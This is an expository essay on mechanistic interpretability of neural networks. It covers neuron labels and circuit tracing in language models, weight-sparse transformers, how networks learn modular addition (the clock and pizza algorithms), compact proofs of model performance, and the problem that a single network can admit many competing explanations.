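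The connections were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest of the up to 500,000 possible connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. That is few enough to list, but too many for anybody to simulate the circuit by hand. Reading them at five seconds each would take about 139 hours, even though the task amounts to choosing between "is" and "are".

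The labels on these neurons also described the circuit poorly. They came from an earlier project, in which language models wrote 20 descriptions of each neuron and a simulator picked the one that best predicted its activations. One neuron that mattered for the noun's number had the label "direct references to objects or concepts" for its negative activations. The researchers read the texts that activated it most and found that it fired on plural subjects in English. Another, labelled as responding to words for "qualities or categories", fired on plural nouns in several languages. Both labels miss plurality, the property the circuit needs, but the researchers could see it because they already knew that the neurons affected agreement.

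### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Subject-verb agreement depends only on the number of the subject. Arora and colleagues also studied a question that seems to need an intermediate step: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model might get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

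They traced 257 neurons with a sizeable contribution to the answer, leaving out 12 that are active on every task. They then picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Examples of what the neurons respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | the word "capital" in English or several languages |
| State | 6 | the word "state", statehood |
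| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | text in which the name of a capital comes next |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

Two neurons, one in layer 6 and one in layer 21, make up the "Texas" group and represent the intermediate step. The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4 and looking at the model's new answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence for a separate Texas step, because suppressing "Texas" should have made little difference if the model had only a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

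Changing any group of neurons except "state" changed the model's top answer. The researchers could not change the answer using the six "state" neurons, even though these had sensible descriptions and high contribution scores. Another problem is that a neuron described as being for words ending in "un" helps the model say "Austin", a role that is hard to guess from that description.

Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had a large effect by itself. It belongs to the "say a capital" group and is labelled as responding to the word "is" in references to state capitals. The researchers varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions of the same kind. On most of them, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL had not led to a result like this, though the researchers found neuron 8079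 by its contribution and consulted its label afterwards.

The groups contain 23 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers chose them partly because their descriptions made sense. The diagram leaves out the other 234, which also contribute to the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably comprehensive circuits are still too large for people to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe neurons.

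They also traced circuits for adding two numbers below 100, where the labels were even less useful. For each final digit, they looked for neurons that contribute to the answer only when the sum ends in that digit. One neuron contributed more to a sum ending in 1 than to other sums 99.9% of the time. Its label is about the word "and" before lists. The neuron for sums ending in 7 has a label about the format of years. That label may fairly summarize the ordinary text on which the neuron fires, but nobody would infer the neuron's role in arithmetic from it. They found these neurons by running all 10,000 sums and sorting the neurons by their contributions.

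### The same question in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Dallas question came from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which had traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method in detail. Instead of neurons, it uses features from a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's neurons. The transcoder has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.

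The researchers replace the neurons with the transcoder to get a "replacement model". It doesn't match the original exactly, so they add error terms that make up the difference on each prompt. Nobody can interpret these terms, but their size measures how much the features miss. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. The researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, remove the weakest contributions, and draw what remains as an attribution graph. Finally, they group features with related meanings by hand.

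For the Dallas question, the graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also shows a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use this association as well as the intermediate step. The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They grouped and labelled the features before measuring any effects. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and suppressing "capital" did the opposite. Both results matched the graph.

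In their best test, they traced the same question about Oakland, found the "California" features, and returned to the Dallas question. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", the model answered "Sacramento". This interchange intervention on a group of features shows that later parts of the model use the group as the name of a state to look up its capital. Knowing when the "Texas" features fire would not have been enough to establish this.

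Lindsey and colleagues found the method satisfying on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they say that even there the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. The transcoder can also distort a circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, on a small artificial model whose workings were known, a transcoder could turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same outputs. For the Dallas question, such a distortion would hide the Texas step rather than invent it, so the swap is still convincing. But the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" might partly be an artefact.

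Arora and colleagues found the same six groups in a different model, using its own neurons instead of learned features. One reason may be that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for features whose incoming and outgoing weights both closely matched those of a single neuron. Such features were scarce in early layers but typically accounted for about half of all feature activations in late ones. They were also the features that reliably reappeared when the researchers retrained the transcoder from different starting weights. Unlike Anthropic's, these transcoders each covered one layer, so the result may not carry over exactly.

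This supports using neurons as units of analysis, but it doesn't show that short labels describe them adequately. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder features by their strongest activations, but harder to tell apart by their activations over the whole range. A transcoder feature typically fired only about a third as often as the neuron it copied, and had apparently kept only the part of the neuron's activity that looks coherent. Transcoders also did much better on specific two-word phrases. Across 1,500 such phrases, the best feature's strongest example contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron's strongest example almost never did.

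### When single neurons are too small to measure

Another study seems to contradict the result for neuron 8079. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) studied which parts of a small language model can be deleted without harming its reasoning. The models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and solved grade-school maths problems by writing out the steps. Mishra measured a component's importance by removing it and recording how much worse the model became at predicting the words of a correct solution.

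Removing a single neuron typically changed this error by 0.000024. A dummy change no bigger than the computer's rounding error changed it by about 0.0001, so a typical neuron's effect was about a quarter of the smallest effect the experiment could detect. Mishra also split the solutions in half, ranked the neurons by importance on each half, and correlated the two rankings. Mishra then repeated this with groups of neurons removed together.

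| Neurons removed together | Agreement between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The ranking of single neurons on one half of the data barely predicted their ranking on the other half. Rankings became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons, and the groups' effects rose above the rounding error at about the same size.

A group's importance was also not the sum of its members' importance. Mishra tested 50 groups of 100 neurons. Removing a whole group made the model worse in 45 cases, but adding up the effects of removing its neurons one at a time implied that the model would improve in all 50.

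An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the right output is 10 and the network's output is 11, so the squared error is 1. Four of its neurons each add 1 to the output. Removing any one of them gives exactly 10 and lowers the error to 0. Measured by the change in error when it is removed, each neuron has an effect of −1 and seems slightly harmful. The four effects add up to −4, but removing all four neurons gives an output of 7 and an error of 9, so the group's real effect is +8. Each neuron's usefulness depends on whether the others are there, which a single number per neuron can't express.

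Measurement error may explain some of the disagreement in Mishra's experiment. Each total is the sum of 100 effects, most of them smaller than the rounding error, so a tiny consistent bias could make every total negative. Mishra's quick method for estimating single-neuron effects also failed when checked against real deletions, so the paper draws conclusions only about groups. The evidence that single-neuron importance can't be measured this way is therefore stronger than the evidence about how the effects cancel.

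Cancellation can also make a circuit look better than it is. Testing a circuit of 200 neurons means fixing more than 450,000 others at their averages. Some of those may affect the answer strongly but in opposite directions, so fixing them all together leaves it unchanged. A commenter under *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 post about a different kind of model, suspected that something like this affects recent work on neurons, but had not checked. The commenter suggested removing random subsets of the other neurons, or subsets chosen to disrupt the answer, which would expose such a cancellation. The risk is greatest when researchers search for whichever set gives the best score. Arora and colleagues instead ranked the neurons by their contributions and took the highest, which makes such a cancellation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

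### How both results can be true

The two studies used very different tasks. In the agreement and capital tasks, the model has to choose one word and every example needs the same operation, whereas a solution to a maths problem has many words and the steps vary between problems.

They also measured different quantities. Arora and colleagues looked at the model's answer at the one position where the neurons should matter, while Mishra averaged the error over all the words of the solution. Suppose that removing a neuron raises the error by 0.01 on only one word in a 300-word solution. The average rises by about 0.00003, which is below the rounding error, even though the neuron has a clear role at that word. The same kind of averaging hid the bed and waterfall neurons in image classifiers.

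The agreement circuits needed about 200 neurons, and Mishra's rankings became reproducible for groups of about 100. These numbers hardly conflict, though one is the size of a circuit and the other is the size of the groups in a ranking. Mishra also found that removing the 1% of neurons ranked most important raised the error by 0.70, while removing random groups raised it by at most 0.085. So some neurons matter more than others to reasoning, and researchers can identify them as a group even though they can't reliably rank them individually.

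The single-neuron result is the real exception, but a narrow one. Neuron 8079 controls one kind of answer to one kind of question, and the researchers picked it because it had the highest contribution in its group. Most neurons in Mishra's models might have a similar role on some question, and an average over maths solutions couldn't reveal it. Mishra's study is therefore weak evidence against specialised neurons, but much better evidence against sorting neurons into important and unimportant ones for reasoning in general.

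It also casts doubt on the label "reasoning neuron". To isolate the components that specialise in reasoning, Mishra subtracted each component's importance on ordinary text from its importance on reasoning. Removing the neurons with the highest difference harmed reasoning less than removing the most important neurons. At the 1% level, the error rose by 0.42, compared with 0.70.

In the Dallas example, nobody would have known which of the 257 neurons to group together, or what to expect from suppressing them, without the labels. But the labels "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "Austin" would fit both a model that works out the state first and one that goes straight from Dallas to Austin while its "Texas" neurons fire and affect nothing. The two explanations differ in whether "Texas" depends on "Dallas" and "Austin" depends on "Texas", which the researchers learned from the connections and from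 changing the activations. In Mishra's maths problems, labels for single neurons would explain even less, because the measurable effects come from groups of neurons.

A small study of GPT-2 small found something similar. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested the model on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Some sparse autoencoder features responded very selectively to particular names, but more selective features tended to have less effect on the answer (a correlation of −0.56). When 15 of them were removed at once, the model still got 98% of the sentences right.

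One response is to include a feature's connections in its label. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues argue in *Circuit Insights* (2025) that descriptions based only on activations miss the interactions between features. Before a language model writes a description, their method traces which earlier words made the feature fire, often through an attention head, and which output words it then influenced. It also sorts a feature's examples by the circuit that activated it, so a feature with two causes gets a description of each.

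### Training a model with few connections

All of these methods try to explain models that were trained without any concern for interpretability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to train models that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they forced most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero throughout training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which leaves far fewer interactions to explain. A sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at once, but each active feature may still affect thousands of others.

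The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuits from the models, as in a completeness test, sharply reduced performance on the tasks.

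One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron fires on any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. An attention head uses the output of the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the output of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. A person can work through every step, so the circuit is simulable, and each of its parts has a plain description. The description of the second neuron has to include the sign of its activation, since "fires on quotation marks" would fit both neurons.

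Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This method is flawed because the average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, so two opening brackets among ten tokens give the same average as one among five.

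The researchers used the flaw to predict mistakes. In a very long nested list, the average should fall and the model should wrongly use one bracket. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list should raise the average and make the model wrongly use two. Both predictions were right, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. As with the stuck carry in the microprocessor's adder, knowing how the parts work together let the researchers predict errors on inputs that nobody had tried. The label "detects opening brackets" is correct but wouldn't have been enough to predict these errors.

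Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. Making the weights of a fixed-size model sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger models do better on both measures, but the researchers could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. Interpreting each of these small circuits took a researcher about a working day. In the more complex circuits, some units still had several roles, and some carried information in the size of their activation, as h1 did in the OR network.

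The team also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one by training the two together with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type and translated the change to the dense model, that model became much more likely to use the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

Later work has questioned whether the circuits are faithful. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller than those of dense models. The search for circuits was less reliable when the paper tested it on a nonsense task, in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" if it contains a man's name and "when" if it contains a woman's. No model would have learned this rule from stories, but the search found a circuit of about 30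 units that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 units.

Isolating a circuit from the rest of the model also changed labels. One unit was negative for women's names in the isolated circuit and positive for men's names in the full model, so a label from the isolated circuit would be wrong for the full model. On another task, the search often returned circuits that almost always failed on sentences about two people of the same gender, although the full model got these right 81% of the time. These faults lie in the search for circuits, and a better search might still find small, faithful ones in sparse models.

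Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying single weights over all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, found the places where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. A rule passed if it covered at most half of the text, if keeping the weight only where the rule applied restored at least 75% of the lost performance, and if keeping it only elsewhere restored at most 25%. They then repeated the test on ten new pieces of text.

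In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This is the closest result in these studies to Lipton's decomposability, which requires an explanation for every parameter, but it leaves at least 85% of the nonzero weights without one. The rules that passed have the same limitation as neuron labels, since they specify when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the calculation.

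## A network that adds numbers modulo 113

The circuit that closes quotation marks in Gao and colleagues' sparse model is simple enough to follow by hand, but it does only one small part of what the model does. For a few very small networks, researchers have worked out how the whole network reaches its answers. The best-known example adds numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and then subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. Hours on a clock add up modulo 12 in the same way.

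### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113. It takes in two numbers from 0 to 112, *a* and *b*, and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to almost 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden generalization "grokking".

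The network had learned to add by rotating. Suppose the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 are evenly spaced around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number *a* sits at the angle 2π*a*/*p*, where 2π is a full turn, and adding *b* means turning by a further 2π*b*/*p*. If the numbers go around the circle *k* times instead of once, *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, and *k* is called the frequency.

For each frequency it uses, the network represents a number by the cosine and sine of its angle. If A, B and C are the angles of *a*, *b* and a possible answer *c*, the attention heads and neurons then combine the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

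cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The last weights compare the result with each possible answer:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

This is 1 if *c* is the right answer, because A + B and C then differ by a whole number of turns, and less than 1 otherwise. The network adds up these values over a few frequencies:

score of *c* = sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

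In the trained network, each frequency also has its own weight. The table shows the calculation without these weights for *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, using the frequencies 1, 2 and 3. The right answer is 1, because 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 7 = 1.

| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
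| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but only narrowly when *p* is large. With *p* = 113, any single frequency gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right one. Different frequencies put different wrong answers next to the right one on the circle, so adding several widens the gap. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If these had equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

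### Testing the account

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, of which there are about 1.4 million, one for each combination of input pair and possible answer. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on held-out pairs fell by about 80%. The parts of the scores that the formula leaves out were therefore making the network's predictions slightly worse.

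They also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. The neurons affect the scores through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing them and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. The explanation therefore does well on both of the tests that Arora and colleagues applied to their circuits, faithfulness and completeness.

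Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study how the network learned. At earlier stages of training, they measured how well it did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. The rotation algorithm began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about 9,400. Accuracy then rose suddenly when a training penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers that had been interfering. Someone who watched only the accuracy would have thought that the network learned to add all at once.

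Nanda and colleagues knew what problem the network solves because they had set it. They discovered the algorithm, the middle of Marr's three levels. Language models are harder to study because researchers often have to find out what a group of neurons is for as well as how it works.

### What the neurons' labels leave out

The neurons in this network are unusually easy to describe. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. When the researchers replaced all 433 neurons' activations with the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. A good label for one of these neurons would give its frequency and its phase, the point on the circle where it responds most strongly.

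An automated labeller that looked at top examples would probably miss this. A neuron with frequency 42 that responds most strongly to the number 0 would respond almost as strongly to 35, 43, 70 and 78, because multiplying any of these by 42 gives a number within two of a multiple of 113. The list looks arbitrary to anyone who isn't already thinking about circles. The researchers found the right description using Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves, and then had to recognize what the waves were for.

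Even a perfect list of frequencies and phases doesn't explain how the layer works. The trigonometric identities need products such as cos A cos B, but a neuron can only add up its inputs and turn negative totals into zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that waves for *a* and *b* go into the layer and waves for *a* + *b* come out, but not how hundreds of neurons that can't multiply produce this result together.

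### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues answered this question in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) for a variant of the network that adds modulo 59. The variant's attention heads always give both numbers equal weight, so the neurons alone have to combine them.

Two regularities across the whole layer turned out to matter. Each neuron's phase on the output side is almost exactly twice its phase on the input side, and the neurons' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. If *k* now includes the factor 2π/*p*, a neuron with phase φ adds this much to the score of answer *c*:

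ReLU(cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) × cos(*kc* + 2φ)

This leaves out the neuron's own weight and a factor, shared by all neurons with the same frequency, that depends on *a* − *b*. No single term looks like addition. But if there were a neuron for every possible phase, the sum would become an integral, the area under a curve, and it has a simple value:

∫ ReLU(cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

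where φ runs over a full turn. The right-hand side is the score from the rotation algorithm, apart from the ⅔. A common way to estimate an area is to cut it into narrow rectangles and add them up, which is called numerical integration. The layer does this, and each neuron supplies one rectangle.

Suppose there are only twelve neurons, with phases 30 degrees apart, and that *a* + *b* is 0. Five neurons fire. The one at phase 0 adds 1 to the score of the right answer, the two at 30 degrees on either side add 0.43 each, and the two at 60 degrees subtract 0.25 each. The total is 1.37, and multiplying by the width of each rectangle (30 degrees, or 0.52 radians) gives 0.72, close to ⅔. Because the neurons at 60 degrees lower the score of the right answer, deleting one of them would make it look harmful, but for other sums the same neuron contributes the most. Each neuron's role is to cover its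 part of the circle, which makes sense only in relation to the other neurons.

In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the neurons' sums differed from the exact integrals by 3% to 5%. The team then trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. The error was under 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks.

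They also found that the network uses a small signal that a label would omit. For most neurons, a single frequency explains over 96% of the variation in their input. Much of the remainder is a wave at twice that frequency, which looks like noise in any one neuron. For some pairs, the factor that depends on *a* − *b* is close to zero, so all the answers would get nearly the same score without the extra wave. The wave raises the right answer's score in exactly those cases.

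### Proof as a measure of understanding

A high score for a label or circuit usually comes from a sample of inputs, so it doesn't rule out failures on other inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter measure. A researcher uses an explanation of the model to prove that its accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number. The explanation is good if the guaranteed accuracy is high and the proof is short.

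Running the model on every input can guarantee a high accuracy, but this proof is very long and requires no understanding of the model. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% is trivial. An explanation helps if it shortens the proof without lowering the guaranteed accuracy much. Wherever the explanation doesn't help, the proof has to assume the worst case, so a vague or wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee.

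Their test case was finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, an even simpler task than modular addition. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no neurons. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. The table gives the average guarantee for four of their 102 kinds of proof.

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
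|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it checks every input) | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the model into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The account of what each path does | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same account, with cruder estimates of the leftovers | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs needed more knowledge of the mechanism. Among proofs of a given kind, the guarantee was better for models that fitted the explanation more closely. For example, some proofs assumed that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, and their guarantees were higher for models where this was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it can measure both the accuracy and the simplicity of any explanation of a mechanism.

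Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to their neurons. They proved an upper limit on the layer's error in approximating the exact integral, using a calculation whose length grows with the number of neurons rather than the number of possible inputs. The limit was between 48% and 70%, well above the 3% to 5% error they measured, but any limit under 100% shows that the explanation is informative. A list of the neurons' frequencies and phases, with no account of how they combine, would not have given such a limit.

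The cause of this gap may get worse in larger models. Parts of a network that nobody can explain act like small random errors, which mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof can't assume they cancel without a reason. Gross and colleagues found that after several such errors in a row, the worst case could be orders of magnitude larger than the real error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't build up.

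### The clock and the pizza

Networks can learn different algorithms for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many networks to add modulo 59 and found at least two. They call the rotation algorithm the "clock" and the other, which works inside the circle instead of on its edge, the "pizza".

On a clock face, 10 sits at 300 degrees and 3 at 90. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of 10 and 3, which lies on a line from the centre at 15 degrees. Doubling that angle also gives 30. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it.

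The clock has to multiply, which attention can do. The pizza needs only an average and absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons. Its weakness is with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums are different. The score therefore includes the extra factor that Yip and colleagues later had to deal with:

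pizza score of *c* = |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart by experiment. In the pizza network, the score of the right answer depended on the difference between *a* and *b*, as the formula predicts. When they kept only one of this network's circles, it got every pair with certain differences wrong. The clock network's accuracy didn't vary with the difference. Both networks were perfectly accurate before the change, so their accuracy on sums could not have shown which algorithm each used.

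The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and how much it could use attention. Some networks seemed to be hybrids, and others used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of transformers with two to four layers did. The rest arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of those networks for later.

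*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a more general algorithm. Each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates. In a pizza network modulo 59, for example, the group with frequency 15 favours numbers about four apart. Different groups favour different sets, and only the right answer is in all of them. The paper finds this pattern in both kinds of network. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine a number from 0 to 14.

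The reply is adequate for explaining how networks in general solve the problem, but it is less helpful for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong, because that depends on whether the network uses the clock or the pizza. The distinction between the two may also be less sharp than it first seemed. Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula matched the overall scores of their pizza network better than the pizza formula did (an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match), because the extra waves compensate for the pizza's weakness.

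### Thousands of explanations for one network

The clock and the pizza are different algorithms in different networks, but in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found different explanations for the same network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which was small enough for them to list all of its possible circuits.

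They first found 85 circuits that give the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in each circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the labels fitted the activations and each gate followed from the ones before it. On average, a circuit had 536 such labellings. One reason is that a neuron that outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs can stand for OR or AND, depending on which values count as "on".

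They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry out its steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. The two directions together produced over 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to compute several functions at once.

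This is a serious problem for anyone who labels neurons. Every neuron in a circuit here could have a label that fitted both its activations and its neighbours' labels, yet hundreds of other sets of labels fitted too.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation needn't be unique if it allows people to predict and control the network. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but they found that simplicity did not single one out. It also seems odd to reject an explanation because it has one more neuron than another.

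They find stricter tests a more promising reply. Their circuits only had to work by themselves, without any evidence that the neurons left out made no difference. In Arora and colleagues' terms, the circuits had to be faithful but not complete. Requiring both would presumably eliminate many of the 85. In the modular addition network, the ten directions passed both kinds of test, and experiments could distinguish the clock from the pizza. But nobody has listed every possible explanation of that network, and with 512 neurons nobody could.

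### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a network implements an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for the field, to guard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named steps and a mapping from the network's activations to the values of those steps. The network implements the algorithm if changing a step in the algorithm always gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the network.

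Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example. The algorithm takes four inputs, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and then checks whether the two results agree. In their network, the first check corresponds to a pair of neurons, ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). One fires when *x*₁ is larger and the other when *x*₂ is larger, so the two inputs are equal only if neither neuron fires. "Equal" correctly describes a step the network carries out, but it isn't a correct label for either neuron.

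The definition doesn't limit how complicated the mapping can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a limit, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto any network that solves the task. One assumption is that each layer keeps all the information about the input. A powerful enough mapping can then compute the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and set new activations that make the network give the required answer, whatever method the network uses.

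They confirmed this with language models that had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. The algorithm had a single step, which recorded the order of the names. With a complicated mapping, the interchange interventions succeeded 100% of the time on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear mapping, which only takes weighted sums of activations, the success rate was close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

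Philosophers had met this problem when they asked what makes a physical system, such as a brain, carry out a particular computation. Triviality arguments persuaded many of them that a mapping from physical states to computational states isn't enough unless it meets stricter conditions. Geiger and colleagues think that generalization and prediction are the best guide to which mappings to allow. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this when a complicated mapping failed on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, apparently because it had memorized the names that were.

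A simpler safeguard is to allow only linear mappings. This is reasonable if networks represent concepts as directions, but Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that they sometimes don't. Researchers who insist on linear mappings may therefore miss a real mechanism, but if they allow any mapping, they will find mechanisms that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between the two.

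Nanda and colleagues' explanation largely avoids this difficulty. The mapping from neurons to waves is linear and comes from the network's output weights, so the researchers had little freedom to invent it. The explanation also holds for the 70% of pairs left out of training.

### Other tasks and larger models

Researchers have extended the account to other tasks, including multiplication modulo a prime number. For a time, the method that networks learn for multiplication looked much messier, with every frequency present at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that researchers had been using the wrong kind of wave. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7. When the paper used waves that follow the exponents instead of the numbers, only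 a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clear groups. The neurons would have seemed impossible to label before because of how researchers had chosen to describe them.

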